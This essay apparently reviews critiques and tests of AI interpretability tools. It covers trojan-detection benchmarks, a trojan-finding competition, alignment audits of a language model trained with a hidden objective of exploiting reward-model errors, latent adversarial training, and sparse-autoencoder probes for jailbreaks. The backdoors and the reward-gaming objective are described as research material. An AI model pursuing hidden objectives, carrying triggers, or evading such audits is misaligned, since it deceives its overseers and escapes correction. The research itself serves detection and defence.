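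The revised paper instead scores the maps by their correlation with the trigger's position. On that measure, most of the methods struggled to beat the edge detector, which most of them had beaten in part IV. Both versions of the test reflect poorly on the methods, but how the methods compare with a baseline depends on the measure. Neither version tests whether the maps help a person find a fault.

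Casper's objection in principle is stronger. Like a test set, a saliency map can't expose a trojan whose trigger appears in none of the engineer's photographs. If one of them does contain it, she can see the wrong answer without a map. In part IV, he wrote that he knew of no paper comparing saliency maps with simply looking at examples. The revised benchmark paper cites one, a 2021 study by Nguyen and others, which found a task where the maps did worse. As a counterexample to his own view, Casper cites Ziegler and others (2022), who used attributions on words to help people alter a text step by step until it fooled a language classifier. This took a lot of human effort and only explored variations on a text they already had.

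### Tools that build their own inputs

The other nine tools in the benchmark are feature synthesis methods, which do not need an example of the trigger. They build an input from scratch to produce a chosen response from the network. Seven came from earlier research, including four versions of feature visualisation, a trojan detector called TABOR, and adversarial patches, which are small pictures optimised to make a network give a wrong answer. The researchers added two of their own. One trains an image generator to produce a range of adversarial patches. The other, SNAFUE, starts with artificial patches and searches a collection of natural images for the ones the network represents most similarly.

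For each trojan, the researchers provided each tool with the wrong answer that the trojan caused. The tool made 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. They showed these to people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine.

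With the best single tool, people found the right trigger 49% of the time on average. People who saw the pictures from all nine tools did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adversarial-attack methods and SNAFUE did best, while TABOR and two of the four versions of feature visualisation did worst. None of the tools helped with the style trojans. The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, but people did better.

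For two of the feature-visualisation methods, the researchers visualised the ten neurons near the end of the network that most increased the wrong answer. This helped people less than visualising the output neuron for the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that several neurons together usually carry a feature such as a trigger, and that many of the selected neurons had little to do with the trojan. This is decent evidence that looking at a few internal neurons is a poor way to find an unknown trigger, but it does not test circuit analysis, which none of the nine tools performed.

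By Casper's own standard, his benchmark has some gaps. The benchmark compares interpretability tools with one another and with guessing, but not with Bob's method of looking through the training data, which contained the relabelled photographs. Casper had objected to researchers choosing tests that suit their own methods, and the strongest tools here included his own earlier technique and two new ones by the benchmark's researchers. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier than real debugging, where an engineer doesn't have a list of eight possible answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on details of the survey, and that planted trojans may be much easier to find than real faults. They do not claim that failing the test proves a tool worthless.

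### The 2024 competition

Other people could try to beat these results in the competition Casper had announced. It took place at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and used the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges. In one, entrants had to beat the 49% record with a new method for showing people the 12 known trojans. Yun and others did so with a modified version of the image generator from the original benchmark.

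In the other challenge, entrants had to discover four secret natural-feature trojans by any means they liked. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of the five entries, two found all four, two found three, and one, which used SNAFUE, found only the spoon. This was harder than the survey in one respect, because entrants had to name the triggers themselves rather than choose from a list. It was still easier than detecting deception, because they knew that there were four trojans and which wrong answer each one caused.

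One of the two perfect entries came from Yun and others. The other was TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, which works with words instead of pictures. It translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's internal activity and measures how strongly that direction affects a given answer. To find a trojan automatically, it compares the suspect network with an ordinary one trained on the same kind of photographs and lists the words that affect only the suspect network. Yun and others also used differences between the trojaned network and a clean one. An engineer can do this when somebody has tampered with a standard model, but she may not have a clean version of a new model that developed a hidden goal during training.

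Across the benchmark and the competition, several methods succeeded on all the patch and natural-feature trojans, but none worked reliably on the style trojans. Casper and colleagues took this as encouraging evidence that tools for vision models can help people find harmful combinations of ordinary objects. They called using trojans a "basic sanity check" and recommended extending the tests to language models and real problems.

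### Audits of language models

In March 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment that resembles deceptive alignment more closely. Its researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated systems that rate answers during training, even by exploiting those systems' known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. This kind of investigation is called an alignment audit.

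Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The researchers then studied eight auditing techniques, this time already knowing the objective.

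This audit answers some of Steiner's complaints about trojans. The model had a goal that could affect many of its answers, and the teams had to work out for themselves which behaviours were suspicious. By Casper's standard, however, the result does not show that interpretability was needed. The same three teams had both the weights and the training data, so their advantage over the fourth team could have come from either. A planted objective also leaves evidence in the data used to plant it, while an engineer whose model had acquired a goal by accident might find nothing so explicit in the training data.

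An auditing benchmark from February 2026 separates the tools more cleanly. It replaces the human teams with an AI agent that questions a model over many turns and tries to identify the planted behaviour. Researchers can run the same agent with different tools and see how much each one adds, which is close to the single curve that Casper asked for in part II. They tested three groups of tools:

- **Black-box tools** that change how the agent prompts the model or samples its replies. The agent can, for instance, write the first few words of a reply and let the model finish it.
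- **Black-box tools with a helper**, in which a second AI model assists the agent.
- **White-box tools** such as sparse autoencoders, and steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

The agent did best with black-box tools. This supports Casper's 2023 claim that mechanistic methods have no unique ability to find hidden faults. It is better evidence than the 2025 audit because it compares tools under similar conditions. But the comparison only shows how well one agent used the tools, and a person or a more capable agent might get more out of the white-box ones.

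Anthropic's 2026 work on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), by contrast, suggests that interpretability tools can help auditors find hidden goals. An NLA describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, and is trained so that a second network can reconstruct the activity from them. An auditor can then read a description instead of a list of active features. In Anthropic's tests, auditing agents uncovered a model's hidden motivation in 12–15% of runs with NLAs, compared with less than 3% of runs without them, even with other interpretability tools.

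At least a fourfold improvement over the baseline is the kind of result Casper wanted, and the test measures what the agent found rather than how convincing the sentences sounded. But the agents still missed the hidden motivation in at least 85% of runs, and the company that reported the test also developed the tool. These numbers also do not overturn the result from February, because the agents faced different models and had different tools. A direct comparison would give the same agent NLAs in some runs and the best black-box tools in others.

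Anthropic has also used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. These models matter more to an engineer than a test model does, but nobody knows beforehand what faults they have. To meet Casper's standard in these audits, an NLA would have to lead auditors to a fault that the cheaper methods had missed and that the auditors could confirm in the model's behaviour.

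## The proposed reforms and the field's response

In part XI of the sequence, published in February 2023, Casper proposed reforms that included tests on real models. He wanted a toolbox of efficient, automatable tools that had each proved useful for an engineering task, and he did not expect any single method to solve everything. He also asked researchers to weigh gains in safety against gains in capabilities, because if more powerful AI arrived sooner, there would be less time for safety research and regulation.

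He suggested benchmarks for each of his three engineering tasks. Researchers could test prediction by looking for trojans, as in his own benchmark, and control by implanting or removing trojans cleanly. They could test replacement by trying to recover the function used to design or supervise a network. He wanted the next benchmarks to cover language models.

Casper thought only red teaming, in which people deliberately look for faults in a real system, was better than a good benchmark. A researcher who confirms a real fault has not picked an easy toy task, and her tool has to compete with everything else people have tried on that system, though she can still leave out the systems where it found nothing. He also hoped such findings would persuade regulators to require audits before a model's release, much as the US requires clinical trials for new drugs.

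He called combining tools "low-hanging fruit", since few papers studied how tools interact. The example he wanted to follow was a 2017 paper by Hessel and others, which greatly improved a standard reinforcement-learning method only by combining existing techniques. He also cited his trojan benchmark as an "excellent example" of several tools beating one. That overstates the result, because the difference was not statistically significant. He repeated his call from part VI for automated ways of translating networks into programs. Of his proposals, the one he went on to work on for several years was latent adversarial training.

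### Latent adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. This fails if nobody can find the triggering input, as when a model misbehaves only if it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Latent adversarial training, an idea Casper takes from Jermyn (2022), changes the model's internal activity instead, so developers don't need to find the trigger.

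1. The developers choose a behaviour they want to remove and run an ordinary input through the model's early layers.
2. They search for a small change to the resulting activity that makes the later layers produce the bad behaviour.
3. They adjust the model's weights so that it behaves well even with that change in place.
4. They repeat the search on the updated model, because the old change may no longer work.

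Write *f* for the early layers, *g* for the later ones, *x* for an input and *y* for the desired output. The developers look for weights that minimise the average over the inputs of

max *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*), taken over all changes *δ* no larger than *ε*,

where *L* measures how far the output is from the desired one. The hope is that some *δ* puts the model into roughly the state that the real trigger would have caused. If *ε* is too small, the search may never reach that state, and if it is too large, the training may damage the model's ordinary abilities.

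Casper proposed a test that needs no deceptive model. Language models learn to produce phrases that are normal English but do not occur in their training text. Researchers could choose some of these phrases and train the model never to say them, even when its internal activity is altered. The phrases resemble deception because training encourages them even though they are absent from the data. The test still requires someone to name the unwanted behaviour in advance, which was Steiner's main worry about deception.

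In a 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues reported that latent adversarial training made language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviours. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, he recalled that they "made the numbers go up" and released the models, and that researchers at Scale AI were red teaming them less than a month later. He said he had become part of an "arms race", somewhat to his chagrin. In part XIV he noted that Yu and others (2024) had tried adversarial training based on a direction in a model's activity that controls refusals, but had not outperformed latent adversarial training.

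He gave his reason for continuing in another talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*: safety training mostly makes models behave well on the surface, and the harmful abilities underneath can return after an unforeseen attack or a modification to the model. The reported gains are in robustness to behaviours that the researchers had chosen to suppress. This is useful, but it falls short of removing a hidden goal that nobody has identified.

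### Ten forecasts

On 5 May 2024, Casper made ten forecasts about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper came out on 21 May, and he scored his forecasts the same day in *EIS XIII*. His original wording and probabilities appear in the question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events.

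| What the paper would do | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2. Turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the effect | 95% | Yes |
| 3. Give a cherry-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Fine-tune a model through its SAE features and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
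| 5. Show that running a model through an SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
| 6. Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, competitively | 25% | No |
| 7. Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| 8. Use an SAE to detect anomalies | 15% | No |
| 9. Do latent adversarial training on SAE features | 10% | No |
| 10. Make arbitrary edits to a model, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

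(LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.)

Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each forecast that came true and −*p* for each that didn't, where *p* was the probability he had assigned to that forecast. The paper's total score is therefore the number of forecasts that came true minus the sum of the probabilities, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations, but the score is weak evidence of that. Assuming the forecasts are independent, his probabilities imply a 33% chance that the paper would achieve none of the last seven. They also imply a standard deviation of about one forecast in the total, so a shortfall of 0.74 is unremarkable. The forecasts themselves were very good, since the outcomes he rated above 50% were exactly the ones that happened.

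Casper's grading depends on whether Anthropic's demonstrations count as practical. Zack M. Davis asked in the comments whether steering the model by turning its features up and down didn't already count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had worked "under a streetlight", choosing edits to suit what their method could already detect, when they should have started from a list fixed in advance. He added that they had not compared SAE edits with fine-tuning or other ways of changing a model. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because training an SAE takes a lot of computing before anyone can make an edit.

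The Manifold question was whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved "no" on 2 June 2025, after its creator presumed that this had not happened and invited objections. Reaching eight would have required at least five of the seven harder items, so the result does not show whether anyone had achieved one or two of them.

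### The charge of safety washing

Casper's larger complaint in *EIS XIII* was about how Anthropic presented its work. He had begun to wonder whether its interpretability research was better explained by "safety washing", the use of safety for publicity, than by practical safety work. He objected to general claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and said the paper had left out earlier work on interpretability illusions. He noted that Anthropic did not take part in peer review and that its employees promoted each new result heavily. He also thought this publicity had contributed to a policy memo claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box nature of AI models.

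Cody Rushing replied that the memo came from the venture capital firm a16z, and that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that much work remained. Nanda agreed and blamed the firm, not Anthropic. Casper called their points "basically fair", though he still thought broad claims about interpretable features contributed to the misconception. Chris Leong defended the research itself, arguing that it was important to learn whether the technique worked on large models and that outside researchers could not run that experiment.

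Other replies supported Casper on the substance. Greenblatt thought people systematically overrated this team's work, and that this was especially bad in a field that hopes to test for subtle and dangerous failures. Aaron Scher gave an example, which he admitted was cherry-picked, of text that was plainly about AI escaping control but only weakly activated the feature for that subject. An engineer using the feature as an alarm might have to make it trigger at almost any activation above zero.

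These comments make a good case that the paper's claims were too broad and that it included too few comparisons. They reveal little about Anthropic's motives, since researchers who sincerely care about safety can also oversell their results and leave out baselines.

### Five tiers of rigour

By October 2024, when he published part XIV, Casper was more hopeful. He sorted safety-oriented interpretability work into five tiers.

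1. Pontification, in which researchers simply assert that they have interpreted a model.
2. Basic science, in which they use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and show that it holds.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations, in which they do a useful type of task on an easy or hand-picked case.
4. Useful engineering, in which they do a useful task that other methods can't do, or can't do as well.
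5. Net safety benefit, in which they show that a tool reduces risk more than it helps to advance capabilities.

He put Marks et al. (2024) high in tier 3. They removed a known gender bias from a small model without needing examples that separated gender from what the model was supposed to classify. A person read through the SAE features that the classifier used, decided which were irrelevant to the task, and switched them off. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues later turned the task into an automated test of SAEs, with a language model in place of the person. Deleting gendered words from the text also did well on this test, so the original result is weaker evidence for SAEs.

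Casper thought Schut et al. (2023) had "barely" reached tier 4. They extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. He judged that this would have been hard to do another way. The study is a good example of a useful result, although it improved people's chess and did not find a fault in the program.

Casper did not think any work had reached tier 5. He now wondered whether he should have worried less about mechanistic interpretability failing and more about the effects of its success, because the effort would be a waste from a safety standpoint unless its safety benefits outweighed its harms. He expected mechanistic tools to favour defenders, since removing a capability should usually be easier than adding one. But he had little confidence that AI companies would use the tools only for good, and thought outsiders would find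 it hard to check whether they did. One commenter replied that AI would become capable anyway, so better tools for understanding it were worth the risk. Nobody in the exchange proposed a way to weigh the benefits against the harms, which makes tier 5 much harder to apply than tier 4.

Part XIV also contained eight new forecasts about what the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would achieve. Casper gave 60% to a competitive fix for a harmful behaviour and between 10% and 20% to each of the others. These probabilities added up to 165%, which implies an average of 1.65 achievements in the paper. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought the sum should be well under 100%, because his team would probably write a separate paper about any one of these results, and the next paper might contain no practical application or might report a negative result. He recommended forecasting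 what would happen by a given date. Casper still found an average of 1.65 plausible, but promised not to complain too much about a paper that achieved one of the eight really well.

Nanda had started a prediction market on whether SAEs would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. It stood at 63%, and Casper said he would bet on "yes".

### Sparse autoencoders against baselines

Most tests in early 2025 had the opposite result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect something, such as whether a headline made the front page. They trained two groups of probes on each of 113 datasets. One group applied five standard methods directly to the activity. The other used only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

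Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs would help an engineer who already had the standard methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. When they added SAE probes to the options, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. This can happen because the method that does best on validation data may do worse than another on new examples.

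The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half the labels. SAEs gave no average gain in any of these tests. On eight datasets with altered test examples, such as cartoon characters in place of historical figures, ordinary probes did better. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that promising results for SAEs had "initially tricked" them, and that the gains disappeared whenever they found a strong enough baseline.

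Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result and changed its plans in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new datasets with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) that were absent from the training data. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one. An ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

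A further test suggests that this was partly because the SAE had lost some information the task needed. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity scored 0.04–0.05 lower in AUC on the new data than probes trained on the activity itself. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to remove misleading patterns from the training data, which also helped the linear probes.

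Smith and colleagues did not think their own results alone justified a change of direction. They also cited other teams' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the shortage of convincing successes. They gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it, but kept SAEs as one tool among several.

For steering, the main test is *AxBench* (2025), by Wu and others. A language model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, while researchers try to make it bring in a concept such as baseball. Another model rates the result 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

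3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*),

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. A method can't do well by filling the text with baseball at the expense of the poem. Wu and others found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and that simply telling the model to include the concept worked much better than SAEs or LoRA.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen thought *AxBench* had used badly labelled features, so they matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, instead of using one for all of them as *AxBench* had. With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA but remained behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen say prompting may be an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions, though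 an engineer would have no reason to care about that.

Their method also removed features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept only the 50 that best matched a tag. The results show that some SAE features work well for steering, but not that an engineer who needs a particular concept will find a feature for it. Casper had asked for evidence of the latter when he wanted the list of edits fixed in advance.

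### Discovering what nobody has named

Defenders can answer that these tests use SAEs for the wrong task. Each test starts with a concept that has already been named, and anyone with labelled examples of it can train a probe directly. SAEs learn their features without labels, so they might be better at revealing concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, Smith and colleagues found that one feature separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to detect question marks. They realised that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by learning punctuation.

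This is a better argument for SAEs than their record on probing or steering, but baselines matter here too. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe. People can also misread what an SAE finds. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God", which might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the idea. The hidden-objective audits are a fairer test of discovery, because the auditors do not know what they are looking for.

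SAEs may also improve. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a researcher giving Anthropic's Claude a benchmark made of synthetic data and leaving it to work overnight. The best SAE's score rose from 0.88 to 0.95, then to 0.97 within another day, matching an ordinary probe. The correct features are known in synthetic data, so the scores don't measure how well the improved SAEs would work on a real language model.

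### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

Researchers also disagree about what SAEs are for. Smith and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" goal, finding the true units of a model's computation, from a "pragmatic" one, finding an account that helps with a task even if it is imperfect. They doubt that current SAEs come close to the ambitious goal, and are not sure that a true set of concepts exists. Nanda, a co-author, has since become the main advocate of the pragmatic position, while Leo Gao, who worked on SAEs at OpenAI, has defended the ambitious one.

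The two camps differ most over what a failed test means. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs will ever help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should let researchers do something new today. Researchers with the ambitious goal can reply that science often has no practical use at first, and Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore without fixed benchmarks. The DeepMind team grants part of this, since it found the results of practical tests surprisingly hard to interpret. But researchers with the ambitious goal still need some sign of progress other than the reconstruction scores that had disappointed Nanda.

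Researchers inside the field now call for stronger comparisons. In a talk, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger said that researchers who steer a model to be angry should also try fine-tuning it on angry text, or just asking it to be angry. Casper made the same demand in 2023, but this does not show he caused the change. He wrote in *EIS XIII* that critics had been making the point for "the better part of a decade", and cited papers going back to 2016.
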